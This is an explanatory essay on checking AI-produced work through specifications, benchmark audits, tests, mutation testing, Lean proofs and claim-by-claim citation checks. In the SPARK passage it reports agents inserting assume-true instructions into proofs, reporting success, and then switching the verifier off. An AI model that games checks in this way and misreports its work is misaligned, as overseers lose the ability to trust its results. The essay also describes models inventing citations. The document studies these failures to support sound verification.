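Jackson also warns against building descriptions on everyday words that seem clear. An airline's developers might treat "flight" as a basic term and then have to decide whether a cancelled flight is a flight. The same problem arises with k in the bill-splitter. If one friend left before the main course, two honest checkers could count different numbers of people and disagree about whether the function returned enough shares.

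### Four gaps and the Verification Contract

Sion and April build on this framework to describe four gaps between what people need and what happens when they use the program.

| Gap | Lies between | Example from the bill-splitter | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | the need and the specification | one friend had only a salad | a person approves the criteria |
| Conformance | the specification and the program | three people pay 999 cents | check the program against the specification |
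| Evaluation | the tests the producer can see and the specification | the visible tests use only parties of two, four and five | keep other tests from the producer |
| Model | the assumptions and actual use | the total leaves out the tip | watch the program in use and revise the criteria |

Checking against a specification can close only the conformance gap. Withholding tests addresses the evaluation gap, which Sion and April measure as the share of programs that pass the visible tests minus the share that pass hidden tests of the same specification. The requirement and model gaps remain, because any check against the specification relies on the specification and its assumptions being right. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, likewise argues that when there are what he calls specification defects, automated checks will confirm the wrong thing, and finding the mistake takes user testing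 and observation of how people use the product.

Sion and April want a person to approve a list of claims in advance. The list is part of what they call a *Verification Contract*, which gives, for each requirement, guarantees that could prove false, the evidence each one needs, and any open questions. Their example is a document service in which users may read only the documents they own. One guarantee is that no request by user A returns a document belonging to user B, whether A opens it directly, searches for it, pages through a list or exports it. Others cover requests without a login, expired logins and deleted documents. The evidence includes tests of long sequences of requests, and the tests must detect every one of a set of faults planted in the access checks.

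The contract also leaves open whether an administrator may read everything. This question is listed last, but it is important because if the answer is yes, the guarantee about users A and B is false as written, and a checker who applied it strictly would reject a correct program.

An agent can draft the contract, and Sion and April want whoever approves the contract to inspect it instead of the code. Its length depends on the number of requirements and risks, so it should stay readable even if the program becomes unreadable. They would also demand more evidence where mistakes would do more harm. A function that formats text might need only a few examples, while an access rule needs the planted faults as well.

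This is still a proposal. Sion and April gave their checkers the specification directly and produced no contracts, so their experiment doesn't test whether approving a contract helps people make better decisions. It does suggest that reading a specification before the code is a good way to find open questions, since checkers who did so raised at least one in 91% of runs, though none of them asked about the administrator.

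### Criteria that fit somebody else's solution

Criteria written before the work can still fit a particular solution if their author had that solution in mind. SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks from Scale AI, has this problem on a large scale. In each task, a model must add a feature to an existing project so that new tests pass and nothing else breaks. The tasks come from the projects' histories, so the tests usually accompanied a change that a human programmer had already made.

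OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026). It had recommended the benchmark because of faults in an older one, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that engineers found material problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks from the older benchmark. The 138 were tasks that a model had repeatedly failed, so the rate across all 500 was probably lower.

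OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks in the replacement benchmark. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to each project then reviewed those 286 by running tests and studying failed attempts, repeating the investigation several times before a researcher made the final judgment. In a separate review, five experienced engineers assessed each of the 286 tasks and formed their own opinions before looking at the filter's analysis. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

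Most of the defects fell into four categories:

- *Overly strict tests* demand details of the implementation that the instructions never mention, so they reject programs that work.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the feature, so incomplete programs pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

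Low coverage produces false acceptances, and the other three mainly produce false rejections. OpenAI says the tests are strict because programmers wrote them to confirm one specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post published the day after OpenAI's original recommendation, gives examples from its author's Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. One task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supply an email address, so they never check the new feature. In another, the original programmer had made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the tests were based on that faulty version. They require the program to return false when checking whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, so a correct program fails.

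According to the post, lenient tests are the most common problem, whereas OpenAI's agents found low coverage in only 4.1% of tasks and its engineers in 9.4%. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but lenient tests are probably easier to overlook than tests that reject correct programs, because a faulty program that passes leaves no error message to investigate.

The best models' pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the models failed only 19.7% of all tasks, then the broken tasks they passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lenient tests could explain many of those passes. In other cases, a model may have guessed an unstated detail or remembered the original solution, neither of which the score is supposed to measure.

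### Rules that only a specification supplies

Zietsman ran three small experiments on what an AI reviewer misses when asked to check work without criteria. Each used five short Python functions with one planted fault apiece. AI reviewers read each function five times without a specification. Separately, a program ran scenarios that stated in advance what the function should do, in the form "given this situation, when this happens, then expect that result".

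The first experiment used five textbook faults, such as a wrong leap-year rule for century years. Both Claude and the scenarios detected all five in every run. Such faults are familiar enough that a reviewer can supply the criterion from memory.

The second experiment used faults that violate only the conventions of some profession. At first, the descriptions inside the functions stated those conventions, which gave the reviewer a specification, so Zietsman replaced them with neutral ones and ran the test again. Claude then caught three faults every time and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never caught the fifth, in a function that estimated interest rates by drawing a straight line between two known points, where bond markets use a logarithmic method. In all five runs, Claude raised a different concern, about whether the data were sorted, and declared the function correct.

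For the third experiment, Zietsman used a panel of four reviewers and five more obscure conventions. The scenarios again caught every fault. The reviewers caught them in this many runs out of five:

| Faulty rule | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
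| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the medical rule, a code for the external cause of an injury cannot be the main diagnosis, and none of the four reviewers found the violation. The fuel function wrongly gave jets the 45-minute reserve meant for piston aircraft and gave piston aircraft the 30-minute reserve meant for jets. Claude asserted in every run that the swapped figures were the official rule. A person who relied on that review would have become more confident in the faulty function.

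The results depended heavily on whether the tools had access to clues about the answer. Amazon Q caught the gas-day fault in all five runs until Zietsman removed an unused line of code that hinted at it. Gemini's first results were useless because it had found and read the specification files on the computer, so Zietsman reran it without access to them.

The scenarios' perfect record is much weaker evidence than it seems, because Zietsman planted the faults and wrote the scenarios to catch them. Someone writing criteria for real work doesn't know which faults will appear. The experiments are also far too small to give reliable rates, and two of the four reviewers in the panel run on models from Anthropic. None of the experiments compared a reviewer that had the specification with one that didn't, which would show whether catching these faults takes an executable scenario or just a sentence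 stating the rule.

The experiments do support the view that a rule missing from both the code and the reviewer's memory has to come from somewhere else, which is a reason to involve people who know the field before the criteria are settled. The dietitians in the study by Szymanski and colleagues supplied figures for sugar and fibre before seeing any answer. Zietsman would still use AI reviewers for problems that are hard to state as criteria in advance, such as a program left halfway between an old design and a new one. Such faults are among the reasons maintainers reject code that has passed its tests.

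## Checking code with tests and proofs

The friends' criteria require 24,012 runs of the bill-splitter. A computer can finish them in a moment, but checking the results requires knowing the right shares for each run, and nobody will work out 24,012 answers by hand. Testers call this the *oracle problem*, where inputs are easy to produce but the right outputs for most of them are unavailable. A program that always gave the right output would solve the problem, but anyone who had one would seldom need the new program.

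Testers therefore make do with oracles that rule out many wrong answers without supplying the right one.

### Four kinds of oracle

In a *worked example*, someone works out one answer in advance:

```python
assert split(900, 3) == [300, 300, 300]
```

Python's `assert` stops the program with an error if the condition after it is false. A worked example is exact and easy to read, but it covers only one input and can be too strict, like the answer key that rejected 333, 333, 334.

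*Property-based testing* takes conditions that every correct output must meet and tries them on many inputs. The four conditions on the bill-splitter translate almost word for word:

```python
for total in range(2001):
    for k in range(1, 13):
        shares = split(total, k)
        assert len(shares) == k
        assert all(isinstance(s, int) for s in shares)
        assert sum(shares) == total
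        assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

These lines carry out all 24,012 runs. When there are too many inputs to list, a library such as Hypothesis can generate a varied sample. The properties being tested can be too weak, however. If a test of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The bill-splitter's four conditions avoid this because together they determine the amounts.

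A *second implementation* can serve as the oracle if it is easier to trust than the first:

```python
def deal(total, k):
    shares = [0] * k
    for cent in range(total):
        shares[cent % k] += 1
    return shares
```

This version deals out the cents one at a time. It would be too slow for very large amounts, but it is easy to see that it's correct, and a test can compare it with the fast version on any ordinary bill after sorting both results. Programmers who rewrite an old system often check the new one against it in this way. If the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. If they agree, they may still share a mistake, so it matters who wrote the second one.

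Sometimes testers have neither a known correct answer nor a second program to compare against. For example, a program that plans the shortest route through 200 towns may be the only source of that route. Testers can still check it by adding a road and running it again. A new road can't make the shortest route longer, so if the planned route gets longer, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Testers call this *metamorphic testing*, and it uses a relation between outputs as the oracle.

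For the bill-splitter, adding one cent to the bill should raise exactly one share by one cent and leave the others unchanged. When a bill split among three people rises from 1,001 to 1,002 cents, the correct function's shares change from 334, 334 and 333 to 334, 334 and 334. The original faulty function's shares all rise from 333 to 334, so it fails the test, even though the tester never specified what any share should be. This test misses errors that affect both outputs equally, such as a 50-cent service charge always added to the first share.

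### Planting faults to test the tests

A passing test suite is evidence that a program works only if the suite would have failed on a faulty one. The most common measure of a suite is *line coverage*, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. The corrected bill-splitter has two working lines, and the worked example with 900 cents runs both, so that example alone achieves 100% coverage.

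To find out what that is worth, one can replace the function's last line with each of these in turn:

```python
return [share] * k                                      # drops the remainder
return [share + extra] + [share] * (k - 1)              # one person pays all of it
return [share + 1] * extra + [share] * (k - extra - 1)  # omits the last person
```

Programmers call the altered programs *mutants* and say that a test "kills" a mutant when it fails on it. Here is how three tests do:

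| Test | Drops the remainder | One person pays all of it | Omits the last person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 cents among 3 gives 300, 300, 300 | missed | missed | caught |
| 1,000 cents among 3 adds up to 1,000 | caught | missed | caught |
| 1,001 cents among 3 gives shares at most one cent apart | missed | caught | missed |

The first test has full coverage but catches only one of the three faults. Its 900 cents divide evenly, so the code that hands out leftover cents runs but has none to hand out. The second test catches the dropped remainder, but charging one person the whole remainder shows up only when at least two cents are left over, as in the third test. The second and third tests together catch all three faults without the first.

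Tools plant such faults automatically, for example by swapping a plus for a minus or "less than" for "at most". Some of the changes are harmless. A version that gives the odd cents to the last people on the list still meets all four conditions, so the tests should let it through. Someone therefore has to examine the mutants that pass the tests before concluding that the tests are too weak.

Planting faults also can't reveal that a test expects the wrong answer. Suppose the agent that wrote the original faulty function also wrote a test expecting 333, 333, 333. If someone alters the function to omit the last person, the test fails and counts as having caught the planted fault, but it would also fail if someone corrected the function.

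### How well the measures predict

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (Leith, 2026) cites a study in which the number and quality of a test's assertions predicted its effectiveness, but coverage did not. This is unsurprising, because a test with no assertions can run every line of code and still fail only if the code crashes.

Planted faults are a better guide, but a rough one. Large test suites tend to catch more planted faults and more real ones simply because they are large. Papadakis and colleagues, whom Leith cites, compared suites of equal size and found only a weak correlation between catching planted faults and catching real ones. Still, the suites that caught the most planted faults tended to be better at detecting real faults than other suites of their size. A suite's score of 80% therefore means little by itself, but it is a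 reason to prefer that suite to an equally large one that scores 50%.

Leith used low scores to find defective tests. Two methods of planting faults each produced a list of the 25 lowest-scoring tests in one project, 42 different tests in all. AI agents inspected them, and five were defective. The 25 highest-scoring tests had no defects. The score can still hide a problem. One test caught 57% of the faults planted in the change it accompanied, although it checked only upper-case letters and the code also handled lower-case ones. Nearly all the planted faults were in surrounding code. The only fault planted in the lower-case branch went uncaught, so checking the uncaught faults would have revealed the gap.

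### Tests by Claude and tests by people

The same study compares tests written by Claude with tests written by people. The Claude-written tests come from Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote over several weeks to analyse compiled Apple programs. Claude had no special instructions about tests, and in 78% of the episodes in which it wrote or edited tests, nobody had asked for them. The human-written tests come from Django and Pandas, two large, long-established Python projects.

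Leith scored hundreds of individual tests from each project in four ways. The first method undid the program change that arrived with a test and checked whether the test then failed. Two others planted artificial faults, one in the lines of that change and the other anywhere in the relevant code that the test runs. In the fourth, AI agents rated each test's design, and a person confirmed the defects that the agents called critical.

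| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django (people) | Pandas (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Faults caught, planted in the change | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Faults caught, planted in code the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical design defect | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The differences are small. On the first measure, Claude's tests are at most 3.3 percentage points worse than Django's, with 95% confidence. There were only six, five and one critical defects, too few to rank the projects. Claude's tests had more defects of moderate severity, mostly assertions that were less precise than they could have been.

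One of the critical defects is a good example of an insensitive check. A function in Extractor looks up a file by its exact path, then by a second method, and finally by any unique partial match. Claude's test was supposed to show that the exact path takes priority, but its sample data contained only one file, so every method would find the same file. Leith disabled the exact-path lookup, and the test still passed. Adding a second file whose path contained the first file's path would have made the test work.

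The first row of the table probably makes the tests in all three projects look better than they are. Some changes added a new function, and undoing such a change makes almost any test of that function fail, because the function no longer exists. Extractor is also a single tool, built by the person who ran the study. Two other projects with Claude-written tests, Quay and AWX, scored 44.8% and 58.8% on the third measure, which suggests that Extractor is not an isolated case, although people may have revised those tests.

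A larger gap is that all these fault-based measures use the finished program as the standard of correctness. They show that Claude's tests detect changes about as well as human tests do, but not that the expected results in those tests are right. Research on older models, which Leith also cites, found that fewer than half of the expected results they wrote were correct, and that they often recorded what the code did instead of what it should do. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) read 299 conversations between developers and AI assistants and list wrong expected results, or test oracles, among the problems that automatic code analysers don't detect. The obvious protection is to write a specification beforehand, so that the tester can check each expected result against it.

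### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Tests check code on some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a range of ways to make a programmer's intentions precise. Running the code can test examples and simple conditions, but stronger logical conditions need a verifier, a program that reasons about the code without running it.

The algebra that showed the bill-splitter's shares adding up was an ordinary proof, and a reader has to follow it to be convinced. A *formal* proof, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it, is one that someone has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that computers normally do the checking. In Lean, the statement about the shares looks like this, with the proof to follow:

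```lean
theorem shares_add_up (q r k : ℕ) (h : r ≤ k) :
    r * (q + 1) + (k - r) * q = k * q + r
```

Lean is a large system with many tools for finding proofs, including AI ones. Users don't have to trust these tools, because every proof they produce goes to the *kernel*, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. If the kernel is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, even one that is ugly, enormous or written by a machine that doesn't understand the subject.

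People still have to judge the statement, the definitions behind it and the axioms, which are the assumptions that the kernel accepts without proof.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, illustrates the first two with Fermat's Last Theorem. It gives a Lean statement that no natural numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but it cannot be proved. The theorem about shares has a similar problem. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 on natural numbers, so the theorem would be false without the condition that $r$ is at most $k$.

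Axioms matter because anyone may add new ones. Someone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can prove it in one line.

The proved statement can also be true but not the one people care about. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and according to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

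Reading the statement can be a big job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. A badly wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

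### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

A day after a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was released, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four criteria, so nobody had to read the proof to establish that the theorem is true.

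The first was that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. In words, if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number $s$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of $s$ is one half. This is the usual form of the hypothesis, except that it explicitly excludes 1, which loses nothing because the usual zeta function has no value there. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement and the definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described their work on both in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have fitted the statement to the proof.

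The second criterion was that the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did and that they had identical copies of the raw proof. One of them published *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), which logs 175,187 files with no errors.

Third, the code had to prove that exact statement, not one with the same name and a subtly different meaning. The community put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that it matched the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library. One of them, Comparator, also takes a list of permitted axioms, according to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean software. Sutherland's log shows that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these let mathematicians treat statements that imply each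 other as equal, treat equivalent objects as equal, and pick an element from any nonempty collection.

The fourth criterion was that the proof be valid. Several checkers tested this on the exported proof, a file of bare logical steps that can't run any code, so nothing malicious hidden in the 17 million lines could have affected the result. On Sutherland's machine, a checker called nanoda accepted the file in 28 minutes, and another called con-leche accepted it in just over three. Older copies of con-leche and a sister program, con-ron, gave no verdict because they didn't support one construction in the proof. Lean's official kernel had passed every compiled file by that evening but was still working through the exported one. By the following afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers in other programming languages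 had all checked the export.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so Claude was involved in the checking. But the files and commands are public, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the quickest check in under four minutes.

### Can the checker be wrong?

Four months earlier, Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of the report. The proof had also passed nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda included the check that the kernel lacked, but the copy used was a week old and still had a different bug, which nanoda's developer had just fixed.

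Paulson (2026), the original developer of Isabelle, another proof assistant, is pessimistic about independent checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed, and he compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down when the first one does. de Moura replies that independent checking still works, since it took two separate bugs to defeat it, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. The details favour de Moura, because an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof, which would have been the first such case Paulson knew of. A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its author had copied the design of that part, including the bug, from the official kernel.

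Lean's developers have since tried to prove the checkers themselves correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how, after AI models became good at finding bugs in the existing checkers, Claude wrote a new one called con-leche under Breitner's supervision, together with a proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists what users still have to trust: the consistency of ordinary set theory, which the proof about con-leche assumes; the official kernel, which checked that proof; and the software that turns con-leche into a running program, which could contain a bug. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into Rust, guards against such a bug, since the same one is very unlikely to occur in both languages. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past all of these checks.

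These checks establish the theorem, but they don't show that an accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down, and found that the Lean version does not follow the written one. An AI translating an argument into Lean can repair or replace a bad step without reporting it. Someone who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but a journal editor deciding whether to publish the written argument has to check that argument separately.

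### Code proved against the wrong specification

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was one line long, and generations of mathematicians had studied it. The corresponding statement for a program is its specification, which is usually new and often written by an AI.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. A verifier proved all 49,280 of the conditions it generated. But for most components, these conditions covered only crashes and similar errors, not whether the program computed the right result.

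One component was for SSH, the standard way to log in securely to another computer. SSH derives each encryption key by hashing four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The verifier accepted the code because no condition specified the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, also worked because it doesn't depend on those keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Testing two copies of the agent's program against each other would have missed the error, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

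An encryption routine in the same collection was correct only for the smallest of several key sizes. Again the verifier proved every condition. The routine passed the published worked examples for the smallest size but failed those for the larger sizes.

The agents also tampered with the proofs. When one agent couldn't prove some conditions, it inserted instructions that made the verifier assume they were true, which amounts to adding axioms, and reported success. Human review caught this and Philipp banned it, but the agent then switched the verifier off for many parts of the code. No automatic rule could simply forbid that, because some code legitimately has to stay outside the proof. The method still saved a lot of labour. One module took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer's version.

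In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a collection of 161 small programming tasks with specifications that people had written in Lean. They judged 80 of the specifications to be wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The specification writers often wrote "and" where they meant "if". Applied to the bill-splitter, this mistake turns "if k is positive, the shares add up" into "k is positive and the shares add up", which is false when k is zero. No program can meet that specification, so trying to prove one correct would reveal the problem. Other mistakes made the specification too weak, and those are harder to notice. When the researchers had agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 write programs and prove that they met the flawed specifications, the agents succeeded on 34, 33 and 24 of them, respectively.

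Planted faults can expose a weak specification much as they expose a weak test. If the bill-splitter's specification left out the rule that the shares add up to the total, a verifier would accept both the correct function and the mutant that drops the remainder. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, automated this check for Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Their tool alters a verified program, keeps the altered versions that the verifier still accepts, and runs them alongside the original on generated inputs. If the outputs differ for an input, the specification allows more than one answer for it.

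One of their examples is a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also passes verification. For a ladder whose single rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original program correctly returns 462.

Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 verified programs from two existing collections and found that 3,323 (85%) had specifications that allowed more than one output for some input. The friends' four conditions are also weak by this standard, because they deliberately leave open who pays the odd cent, so a weak specification isn't necessarily defective. But one specification that a collection had labelled strong was useless, because it accepted zero rungs for every ladder.

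The rate in real projects seems to be lower. In *MutDafny*, Amaral (2025) planted faults in 794 real-world Dafny programs, inspected a subset of the faults that the verifier missed, and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. Some serious systems have also had weak specifications. Silva and colleagues recall that earlier researchers disabled the part of IronFleet, a verified system for coordinating several computers, that stops it from carrying out the same request twice. The altered system still passed verification.

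Worked examples can also test a specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes testing AI-written specifications with cases from programming contests, including inputs that contestants wrote to break each other's programs. For the bill-splitter, a reviewer could confirm in a minute that the specification accepts 334, 334, 333 for a bill of 1,001 cents and rejects 335, 333, 333.

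## Checking documents claim by claim

Testers can run a program and compare its output with the specification. Nobody can run a report, a brief or a literature review, so the checker has to take it apart and test the pieces:

1. Split the text into separate claims.
2. For each citation, ask whether the source exists, then whether the finding is in it, then whether the finding supports the claim as worded.
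3. Recompute the figures from the data.
4. Test whether the conclusion follows.
5. Search independently for what the text leaves out.

Suppose a town library asks an agent whether to stop charging late fines, and the reply includes this paragraph. The library and the studies are invented.

> A 2018 study by Hartley found that late fines do not make people return books sooner. According to a 2021 survey by Brandt, most borrowers who owe money stop visiting. Osei showed in 2022 that libraries that abolish fines lend more books. Our fines brought in £12,000 last year and cost £9,000 to collect, leaving only 15% of the money. Abolishing them would therefore cost us very little and bring the lost borrowers back.

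It reads well, but something goes wrong at every step.

### Splitting the text

The paragraph has five sentences but eight claims, because the sentence about money contains three figures and the last sentence contains two predictions, one about cost and one about borrowers. A checker who treats the last sentence as one claim can confirm from the accounts that the library would lose little money, then approve the sentence without checking whether any borrowers would come back.

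*Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, includes instructions for a model that checks citations by splitting claims into parts. One example is the claim that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. A source that mentions only the launch supports half of the claim.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also change its meaning. An automatic splitter may shorten "most borrowers who owe money stop visiting" to "most borrowers stop visiting", which is a different claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking whole sentences with the full report as context, and it fails a sentence if any part of it is unsupported.

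### Does the source exist?

The checker looks for Hartley's study in several databases and in the journal's table of contents but doesn't find it, because the agent made it up.

Language models often invent references when they write from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. An agent that can search should do better. The test may also have been unusually hard, since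 50 of the passages were originally published with an invented reference and may have had no obvious real one.

Many references are partly real. Among those that led to an actual paper, only about half listed the right authors. When the list was wrong, the model had usually kept the first author and invented the others. One model paired the correct title of a heart study with the index number of an orthodontics paper. Because a link can open a real paper other than the one cited, the reader has to check the title too.

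These references get into print. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to known works. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers contain only a few, scattered among real ones. If a paper has one invented reference among forty, someone who checks five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

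Existing safeguards catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% got past the moderators of the preprint server arXiv. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published journal versions.

Invented references are becoming more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an earlier audit by Topaz's group, which found an invented reference in 1 of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and 1 of every 277 in early 2026. The audit could not establish that language models had produced all of them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and most of the papers were from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at one computing education conference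 rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a legal brief, drafted with a language model's help, that cited nonexistent court decisions. Zhao and colleagues point to reports of invented material in government policy documents.

### Programs that check references

Looking up references is tedious, and conferences have begun to automate it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested automated checkers on 2,526 references. Some were real, and others had faults ranging from a nonexistent journal to a title with one word changed.

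| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program that only looks up the paper's identifier | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Rule-based program, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for doubtful cases | 99.0% | 3.7% |

The last row probably overstates the rule-based program's performance, because the researchers developed the program alongside the test. Almost every model had the most trouble detecting swapped author lists and slightly altered titles.

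Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores well in this test, but half the test references were faulty, compared with about 2% in real submissions. Among 1,000 references with 20 faulty ones, it would catch about 18 and wrongly flag about 158 real ones, so roughly nine in ten flags would be false. The combination in the last row would catch nearly all 20 and wrongly flag about 36.

Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more faults, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Real papers are often missing from one database or another. In *Testing Our Foundations*, researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as invented. It is safer to flag a reference automatically only when several databases lack it or when its details contradict the record, and to send other doubtful cases to a person. Models are also more likely to flag real papers published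 after their training data ends. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of real newer papers.

Which checker is best depends partly on what counts as an invented reference. Conferences haven't agreed whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue is one. Anyone using these tools should decide that before running them, because the definition determines which references a checker should flag.

### Does the source support the claim?

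Brandt's survey exists, but it found that 31% of borrowers who owed money had stopped visiting, not "most", as stated in the paragraph.

Osei's study is a harder case because lending did rise after a library abolished fines. But it rose only for children's books, at one branch, in a year when the branch also stayed open longer, so the study doesn't support a general claim about libraries.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked citations in three ways: whether the link opens, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the claim. They tested 14 models on research questions, using a language model as the judge. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of claims. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would greatly overestimate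 how well the claims were supported.

The low figures partly reflect strict scoring. The judge failed a claim if the source contradicted the facts, or if they were absent or uncertain. The program that extracted the claims also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the writer never meant to attribute to that source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and a third in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The error rates vary across these tests, but all are high enough to make reading the sources worthwhile.

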